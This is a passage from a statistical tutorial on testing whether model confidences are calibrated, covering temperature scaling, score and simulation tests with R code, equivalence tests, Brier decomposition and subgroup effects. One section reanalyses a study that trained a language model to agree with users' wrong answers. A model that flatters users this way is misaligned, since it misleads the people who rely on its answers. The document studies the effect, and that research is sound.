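A test that ignores the letters needs only one parameter. It raises every probability to the same power b and rescales:

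P(Y = j) = p_j^b / Σ_m p_m^b.

A calibrated model has b = 1. If b is below 1, the stated vectors are too concentrated on a few options, and if b is above 1, they are too even. With b = 0.5, for example, a vector of (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) becomes (0.47, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18). Machine learning researchers call 1/b the *temperature* and use it to correct overconfident models.

The temperature scaling formula above uses only probabilities, so it does not need logits, the raw scores a neural network turns into probabilities. Berta and colleagues fit the temperature from log probabilities in this way. A network's log probabilities differ from its logits by a constant that is the same for every option, and the constant cancels when the formula rescales. Vennos and colleagues nevertheless left temperature scaling out of their weight study on the grounds that a random forest has no logits.

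The score test for b = 1 requires no fitting. For each question, take the log of the probability that the model gave to the right option, and subtract the value a calibrated model would have on average, Σ p_j log p_j. The sum of these differences, divided by its standard deviation, is

z = Σᵢ (log p_right − Σ_j p_j log p_j) / √(Σᵢ Vᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the variance of log p_j when option j is drawn with probability p_j. A negative z means that the right options had lower probabilities than the model's own vectors imply, which is overconfidence.

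With four options and the remaining probability divided evenly among the other three, the running example gives a fitted b of 0.73 and z = −26.7/9.09 = −2.94, with p = 0.003. On the same answers, the mean test gave p = 0.017 and the score test of intercept and slope gave p = 0.004. Unlike the ordinary calibration slope, the shared slope b is fitted without an intercept, so overconfidence at every level lowers b instead of being absorbed by one.

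The next table shows how much extra parameters reduce the test's power if the running example's observed accuracies are the true ones and the answer letters have no effect. The shared slope then captures all the miscalibration. The powers come from the chi-square approximation and are rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Test | Parameters | Power, 100 questions | Power, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
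| Four options, shared slope | 1 | 85% | over 95% |
| Four options, MCLLO | 6 | 55% | 90% |
| Four options, full regression | 12 | 45% | 80% |
| Ten options, shared slope | 1 | 80% | over 95% |
| Ten options, MCLLO | 18 | 30% | 65% |
| Ten options, full regression | 90 | 15% | 30% |

The shared slope misses faults that don't make the vectors too concentrated or too even. In the example with stated probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, B and C have the same log probability, so the statistic is the same whichever of them is right. A is right 40% of the time, as stated, so z averages 0 no matter how many questions there are. The shared slope also misses most preferences for a particular answer letter, and faults that cancel out, such as overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others. A question on which all options have equal probability contributes nothing to the statistic.

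A case study by Vennos and colleagues shows such a fault in real data. They tested a neural network on 2,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The MCLLO slopes were all below 1, between 0.54 and 0.87, so the network was overconfident for every category. Correcting it with a single temperature fitted on other photographs lowered the ECE from 0.035 to 0.020, as low as any method they tried. But the MCLLO test still rejected calibration (p = 0.002), mainly because of the cat and dog categories.

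This is a good argument for using the larger test with 2,000 items, but the test would not have helped with 100. A p-value of 0.002 with 18 degrees of freedom corresponds to a statistic of about 40, which is about 22 more than its expected value under calibration. With 100 photographs, the excess would be about 1, and the test needs an excess of about 20 for 80% power.

An evaluator who wants to test more than the shared slope can add a separate intercept for each rank or category while keeping one slope. This model has k parameters, or 4 for four options, and doesn't depend on the choice of reference. Van Calster and colleagues choose among nested models by testing the most complex one first and going on only if that test rejects calibration, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. With few questions, it is better to reverse the order, testing the shared slope first at the full 5%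 level and the intercepts only if the first test rejects calibration.

### One option against the rest

Classwise calibration can be assessed with a separate binary logistic regression for each option, without multinomial regression. Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, recode the outcome as 1 if category j occurred and 0 otherwise, then fit the ordinary calibration intercept and slope using the logit of p_j. Repeating this for each of the k options gives k intercepts and k slopes, and all the earlier advice on estimating and interpreting them applies.

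When the options have an order, such as essay grades from 1 to 5, Edlinger and colleagues suggest splitting the scale at each grade instead. If a model gives a probability for each grade, the evaluator can test the stated probability of a grade of at least 2, at least 3, and so on. This is often closer to how people use grades, for example when 3 is the pass mark.

Testing each option separately requires more questions, because the significance threshold has to be corrected for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125 for four tests and to 0.005 for ten. For tests with one degree of freedom, this raises the number of questions needed for 80% power by about 42% and 70% respectively. The tests are also dependent because the probabilities add up to 1, so if option A receives too much, some other option receives too little. Bonferroni can therefore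 be stricter than necessary, and simulating the distribution of the smallest p-value avoids this.

The mean test cannot detect miscalibration if all the options are pooled, so that 100 four-option questions become 400 pairs of a probability and a right-or-wrong label. Every question has exactly one right option and probabilities that add up to 1, so the average probability and the share of right options are both 25% for any model, however overconfident. The slope can still show overconfidence, but the 400 pairs are not independent, so the standard errors from ordinary regression software are wrong.

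### Label simulation for vectors

Label simulation extends to vectors with one change. For each question, the computer draws one option from the stated vector, so that A comes up with probability p₁, B with probability p₂, and so on. With P as a matrix that has one row per question and y as the number of the right option, the R code for the shared-slope test is:

```
n <- nrow(P); k <- ncol(P)
stat <- function(y) abs(sum(log(P[cbind(1:n, y)]) - rowSums(P * log(P))))
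draw <- function() apply(P, 1, function(p) sample(k, 1, prob = p))
sim  <- replicate(9999, stat(draw()))
p    <- (1 + sum(sim >= stat(y) - 1e-9)) / 10000
```

As before, probabilities of exactly 0 must first be replaced with a small positive value. If the model gave 0% to an option that turned out to be correct, it is not calibrated, and no test is needed to show this.

Silva Filho and colleagues apply this method to their toy set of 30 items, using the classwise ECE, which averages the binned calibration errors of the individual classes. The p-value is about 0.016, while their grouped chi-square test gives 0.0003. The two tests use different statistics, so their p-values need not agree, but part of the gap arises because the chi-square test uses 6 degrees of freedom, which is the number for a model fitted to the same data. For predictions fixed in advance, the test should use 10, which gives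 p = 0.005.

*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) describes the simulation test as adaptable to top-label, classwise or full calibration, depending on the statistic, but the simulated labels always come from a fully calibrated model. This makes no difference for a top-label statistic, because only the chosen option's probability affects whether a simulated answer is right. It can matter for a classwise statistic. If a model is classwise calibrated but not fully calibrated, its errors on different classes may be correlated differently than in the simulation, so the test may reject it at a rate above or below 5%. A small p-value is therefore valid evidence against full calibration, but not necessarily against classwise calibration.

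Kernel tests also work on whole vectors, but with 100 questions they spread their power over many kinds of fault.

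## What a passed or failed test shows

The result of a calibration test depends on the number of answers as well as on the model. Suppose a model's accuracy is 10 points below its confidence at each of the running example's four levels. With 50 answers, this badly overconfident model still passes the mean test about 60% of the time. With 50,000 answers, a model with a gap of only one point almost always fails, because that gap is more than five standard errors, although few users would care about the difference between 80% and 79%.

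Many miscalibrated models would produce a Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value as high as 0.610 on a small sample. *Risk factors analysis and risk prediction model establishment for heterotopic ossification*, whose model predicts abnormal bone growth after elbow surgery, reports that p-value and concludes that the model "had good calibration". Clinical papers often treat a passed test as proof of calibration in this way.

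*A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* interprets a passed test more carefully. Its model passed the same Hosmer-Lemeshow test in an American cohort (p = 0.577), but there were 51% more cases than predicted, the calibration intercept was 0.54 and the slope was 0.67. The paper notes that the test has little power against this kind of error and suggests recalibrating the model. Low power may not fully explain the pass, though. The reported test statistic of 6.6 is compatible with a 51% excess only if the model predicted fewer than about 25 cases. If it predicted more, the test and the other figures must refer to different sets of predictions.

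### Intervals for the intercept and slope

Unlike a p-value, an interval shows how large the miscalibration could be. In the running example, the 95% interval for the mean calibration intercept runs from about −0.95 to −0.09. If the slope is 1, accuracy at 80% confidence is therefore between 61% and 79%. The model is overconfident, but we can't tell from these data whether the problem is serious or negligible.

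The interval for the slope runs from −0.25 to 1.01, so it contains both 0 and 1. Reporting only that the slope does not differ significantly from 1 would hide how imprecise the estimate is.

These intervals are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, an approximation that is less accurate when there are few wrong answers. In R, `confint` applied to the fitted regression gives intervals based on the likelihood, which are usually more accurate on small sets.

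### Testing whether the gap is small enough

An *equivalence test* reverses the usual hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the model is miscalibrated by at least a stated margin, so rejecting it supports the claim that the error is smaller than the margin. To test the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, the evaluator runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin, and must reject the null hypothesis in both. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

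In the running example, the gap is −10 points with a standard error of 4.8, estimated from the spread of the residuals. The 90% interval runs from −17.9 to −2.1 points. If the margin is 5 points, the interval extends well beyond it, so the evaluator can't claim that the gap is smaller than the margin. The next table adds three evaluations with the same mix of confidences and an observed gap of only −2 points.

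| Answers | Observed gap | 90% interval | Mean test, p-value | Gap shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −17.9 to −2.1 | 0.017 | No |
| 100 | −2 | −9.1 to 5.1 | 0.63 | No |
| 1,000 | −2 | −4.2 to 0.2 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 10,000 | −2 | −2.7 to −1.3 | under 0.001 | Yes |

The second and third models both pass the calibration test, but only the third has enough data to support a claim of good calibration. The fourth fails the test but is close enough to calibrated for most purposes.

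With 100 answers and these confidences, the interval extends about 7 points either side of the estimate, so no model could pass with a 5-point margin, even if its observed gap were zero. A calibrated model would need about 600 answers to pass 80% of the time. Showing that the slope lies between 0.8 and 1.2 takes more than 1,100 answers, even if the estimated slope is exactly 1. The evaluator should choose the margin before scoring, based on how large an error would change what users do.

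A small average gap can also hide opposite errors at different confidence levels. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a band around the whole calibration curve. The only assumption is that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises, so an exact binomial bound for any block of neighbouring confidences also limits the accuracy on either side of the block. The band combines the bounds from all such blocks, and with 95% probability it contains the entire true curve. If the band stays within ε of the diagonal everywhere, the evaluator can conclude that no confidence level is off by more than ε.

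In their own example, which uses a large dataset on low birth weight, a model failed over a trivial miscalibration. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test clearly rejected it, even though its calibration band contained the whole diagonal and was narrow at the low risks that matter most. But they say the band needs at least 5,000 observations to be reasonably narrow. In the running example, it would span about 51% to 92% at a stated confidence of 90%. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) extends the method to outcomes other than yes or no.

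### An interval for the squared calibration error

The bootstrap gives misleading intervals for ECE. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) start from a debiased estimate and derive an interval for the squared calibration error, the average squared gap between accuracy and confidence. Taking the square root of both ends gives an interval for the RMS calibration error.

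It is difficult to construct a confidence interval for the squared calibration error because the estimate varies much less when the true error is zero. For example, suppose X is the average of 100 measurements that each have a standard deviation of 1, and we use X² to estimate the square of the true mean. If the true mean is 1, X² has a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the true mean is 0, its standard deviation is only 0.014. A single formula for the interval's width therefore can't work for both calibrated and miscalibrated models.

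Sun and colleagues use two standard deviations for the estimate of calibration error, one for calibrated models and one for miscalibrated models. They build the interval from the one for miscalibrated models and adjust it so that it doesn't go below zero. They then include zero in the interval if the estimate is small enough that a calibrated model could easily have produced it. For a 95% interval, this means an estimate less than 1.645 times the standard deviation for calibrated models.

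In the running example, the debiased estimate of the squared calibration error, with one bin per confidence level, was 0.0037. A calibrated model's estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.0053, which puts the cutoff at 0.0087, so the model passed. The confidence interval for the squared error runs from 0 to 0.024. The interval for the RMS error, its square root, is therefore 0 to 16 percentage points.

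Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval includes zero, a model's provider can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one. On a small set, such an interval shows no more than a passed test does. The running example's interval includes zero even though the mean test and the joint test both reject calibration, because squaring the gaps discards the information that all four have the same sign. The interval's upper end is more informative, and here it allows an error of up to 16 points.

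A test can also rule out perfect calibration without ruling out an arbitrarily small calibration error. For one image classifier, the interval for calibration error ran from 0 to 2.86% but excluded 0 itself.

In simulations with 100 items and 1,000 repetitions per setting, the new method's 90% intervals contained the true calibration error about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it far too rarely when the error was small, and two other resampling methods were reliable but gave wider intervals. The choice of method also changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, whose estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval of 3.0% to 11.3% excluded zero, which would mean perfect calibration, but the new interval of 0 to 8.3% included it.

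The theory assumes a smooth calibration curve and large samples. Some assumption like this is necessary, because Chatterjee and Barber prove that every estimator of this error is badly biased for some distributions. The theory also assumes that confidences cover the whole possible range. A model that uses only a few round numbers violates that assumption, so the calibrated standard deviation in the running example comes directly from the four confidence levels, not from the published formula.

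### What clinical guidance recommends

The intercept, the slope and their tests come from clinical research, but guidance in that field puts little weight on the tests. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 performance measures for STRATOS, an initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods. A journal published the review in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

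The review warns that calibration tests "will often mislead", for the two reasons at the start of this section. It also says that neither the statistic nor the p-value shows the direction or size of the miscalibration, and it calls the Hosmer-Lemeshow test outdated. It treats a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the key tool, because a plot can show that a model's predictions are too high in one range and too low in another. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) also recommend against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, because it relies on artificial groups and has low power, and advise reporting the calibration curve, intercept and slope.

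An AI evaluator who borrowed only the tests would therefore adopt the part of clinical practice that clinical statisticians trust least. Many clinical researchers don't follow the guidance either. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* found that 82% of external validation articles reported a measure of discrimination, but only 18% assessed calibration. Four articles (5%) included a calibration plot.

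The 2024 review also describes a model that would fail any calibration test but still be useful. ADNEX estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted, and its calibration intercept was 0.81 (interval 0.62 to 1.01). Doctors often choose more extensive surgery when the estimated risk reaches 10%. At that threshold, net benefit credits each correctly treated cancer and subtracts one ninth as much for each unnecessary operation. The model's net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for operating extensively on every woman and 0 for operating extensively on none.

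*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) defends testing on the grounds that plots and metrics such as ECE describe the size of an error but can't show whether it arose by chance in a finite sample. The running example supports this. On a calibration plot, the 95% interval for accuracy at 90% confidence runs from 52% to 86% and misses the diagonal, while the other three intervals contain it. A reader would probably conclude that the model is overconfident at 90%, even though at least one of four separate intervals would miss the diagonal nearly 20% of the time if the model were calibrated.

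An interval for the intercept or slope partly addresses this objection, since it also shows whether the ideal value is plausible. With few errors, however, these intervals rely on approximations, while label simulation gives a valid p-value for any number of answers. The clinical criticism applies most strongly to a p-value reported alone. For a small evaluation, it makes sense to report the estimates and intervals first and use one pre-chosen test as a check against reading too much into them.

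### Comparing two models on the same questions

An evaluator often wants to know whether a new model or prompt is better calibrated than the old one. Testing each separately is not enough, because one may pass and the other fail even when the difference between them is small. Comparing their 95% intervals is also unreliable, because although the difference is significant if the intervals don't overlap, it can also be significant if they overlap a little.

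When both models answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together because a hard question is hard for both. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes this shared variation. The Brier score suits this approach because it averages one squared error per question.

Suppose a new prompt leaves all 100 answers in the running example unchanged but lowers every confidence by 10 points. The Brier score falls from 0.237 to 0.227. The standard error of this difference is 0.0096 if the evaluator pairs the scores by question, compared with 0.031 if the evaluator treats the two sets of scores as independent. Getting the same precision without pairing would take about ten times as many questions. Even with pairing, the improvement is only about one standard error (p = 0.30).

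The p-value can come from a *paired permutation test*, which swaps the two models' results on randomly chosen questions. For the Brier score, a swap just reverses the sign of that question's difference:

```
d   <- (confA - yA)^2 - (confB - yB)^2
sim <- replicate(9999, abs(sum(d * sample(c(-1, 1), length(d), TRUE))))
p   <- (1 + sum(sim >= abs(sum(d)) - 1e-9)) / 10000
```

The same swaps work for a difference in ECE, with each model's ECE recomputed after every round. To get an interval for the difference, the evaluator can resample questions with replacement, keeping both models' results for each question together. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) also resamples whole questions, because each of its questions has several responses. ECE's upward bias mostly cancels in the difference if both models are about equally miscalibrated. If one is much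 better calibrated, the interval understates the improvement.

To compare slopes, the evaluator can put both models' answers into one regression and let the slope differ between them. The standard errors have to allow for each question appearing twice:

```
d <- data.frame(q = rep(1:n, 2), m = rep(0:1, each = n),
                x = c(xA, xB), y = c(yA, yB))
fit <- glm(y ~ x * m, binomial, data = d)
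lmtest::coeftest(fit, vcov. = sandwich::vcovCL, cluster = ~ q)
```

The `x:m` row tests whether the slopes differ. It does not show which model is better calibrated, since slopes of 0.8 and 1.2 differ but are equally far from 1. The test also has little power on small sets. With 100 questions and two models like the one in the running example, the slopes would have to differ by about 1.3 for the test to have 80% power, assuming pairing adds none. According to the 2024 clinical review, comparing the calibration of two models often takes more data than assessing one.

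### Did a sycophancy study waste its pairing?

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to agree with users makes it less calibrated. Sahoo used reinforcement learning to reward the open model Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The original and retrained models then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to the option letter it chose. ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103 (p = 0.378), which the paper describes as a directional but not statistically significant effect.

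For the permutation test, Sahoo pooled the two models' answers and split them at random into two groups of 1,000. This ignores which answers belong to the same question, so it compares the observed change with the variation between two independent sets of questions. Both models started from the same weights and had almost the same accuracy (55.6% and 54.9%), so their results were probably highly correlated, and ignoring the pairing would then have lost much of the test's power to detect a change.

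A paired test would have been better, but it probably would not have changed the conclusion. The reported intervals imply a standard error of about 0.013 for each ECE, or about 0.019 for the difference if the two estimates were independent. If the two ECEs had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be 0.006, and the observed change would still be only one standard error. The change would be significant only if the correlation were at least about 0.97.

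The same calculation raises doubts about two other figures. A change of 0.006 with a standard error of 0.019 should have a two-sided p-value of about 0.75. The reported 0.378 is about half of that, as expected from a one-sided test, but the paper describes the test as two-sided. The paper also estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 questions would be enough to detect the change with 80% power. That is about right for a paired test with a correlation of 0.9, but the pooled test would need more than 70,000.

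With the pooled standard error, the 95% interval for the change in expected calibration error (ECE) runs from about −0.03 to 0.04, so the data are compatible with a substantial increase. The non-significant result therefore does not show that sycophancy training leaves calibration intact.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Matta and colleagues describe a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. This model has an ECE of zero and passes the mean test and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. Neither the binned metrics nor the tests penalise it for giving right and wrong answers the same confidence.

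Milder versions occur in practice. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. Many of the models trained to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option, whatever the question. If this narrow range of confidence happens to match a model's average accuracy, its ECE is deceptively low, so the paper includes calibration plots beside every ECE.

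The Brier score captures part of what ECE leaves out. With one bin per confidence level, it splits exactly into three terms:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b/n)(acc_b − conf_b)² − Σ_b (n_b/n)(acc_b − acc)² + acc(1 − acc),

where acc is overall accuracy. The first term is the squared calibration error. The second, called *resolution*, rewards a model whose accuracy differs between confidence levels. The third depends only on how many answers are right. In the running example, the sum is 0.0130 − 0.0035 + 0.2275 = 0.2370.

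A model that gave the same 100 answers and always stated 65% would score 0.2275, which is better than the running example, but nobody knew in advance that the accuracy would be 65%. Always stating 75%, the model's own average confidence, would score 0.2375. Varying its confidence improves the model's score by only 0.0005 over that. Even this gain could be due to chance, because confidences unrelated to correctness would have an average resolution of about 0.007 with four groups of 25.

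The Brier score is a *proper* score, meaning that no other set of confidences scores better on average than the true probabilities. The clinical review recommends such scores for comparing models on the same data but warns that their values are hard to interpret. A model that always gives a confidence equal to its accuracy scores 0.25 if half its answers are right and 0.09 if 90% are, so Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty aren't comparable. Good resolution can also offset poor calibration, and the total score doesn't show which of the two a model lacks.

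The c-statistic, which machine learning papers call AUROC, is a ranking measure that depends only on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the running example it is 0.57, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.69, which includes the 0.5 that uninformative confidences would give. Matta and colleagues computed it for three sources of confidence from one open model on 1,500 factual questions. Stated confidence scored 0.56, the model's token probability that its answer was true scored 0.60, and agreement among 16 samples scored 0.83.

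AUROC does not measure calibration, so an evaluator needs a calibration measure as well. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 article describes two models that predict heart disease, tested on 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. At the usual 20% risk threshold, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

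### Subject areas and new questions

A model can look calibrated at every confidence level because opposite errors in two subjects cancel. The model in the earlier example always states 70% and is right on 90% of arithmetic questions and 50% of legal ones. With 50 questions of each kind, it gets 70 of 100 right, so every test that uses only confidences and labels gives a perfect result. Testing the subjects separately reveals the errors, because the model gets 45 arithmetic questions and 25 legal questions right when 35 of each are expected. Each gap has |z| = 3.1, and the squared z values sum to 19 on two degrees of freedom (p < 0.001).

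The Brier score reveals this fault only when the model is compared with a better one. The model scores 0.21, the same as any calibrated model that always states 70%. A model that gave the same answers but stated 90% for arithmetic and 50% for law would score 0.17. Machine learning researchers call this kind of difference *grouping loss*.

Matta and colleagues argue that a calibrated model can be badly miscalibrated on part of its test set. Their example is the questions the model gets wrong, which proves little because any model that gives its wrong answers more than 0% confidence is overconfident on those questions. Their point is more useful when applied to groups that an evaluator can identify before seeing the answers, such as topics, languages or question lengths. The clinical review suggests separate calibration plots for subgroups, and draws them for women before and after menopause.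 An evaluator should name a few such groups in advance and correct for testing more than one.

Calibration also depends on the set of questions as much as on the model. A clinical model for blocked heart arteries was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. In 4,888 later patients at Innsbruck, it had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) list the usual reasons for such shifts, including different kinds of patients and changes in treatment over time.

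The way people build benchmarks can cause a similar shift. Suppose a model is calibrated on a large pool of questions, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If a benchmark's designers keep every question the model gets wrong and only half of those it gets right, the model's accuracy at 80% confidence falls to 67%. It now looks overconfident, though the model hasn't changed. The same happens to a lesser degree if the designers select questions that similar models get wrong.

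A p-value or interval accounts only for random variation among questions of the kind sampled. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's confidence is reliable for medical advice, for example, needs questions like those patients ask. A thousand exam questions would give a more precise estimate than a hundred realistic ones, but only of the model's calibration on exam questions.
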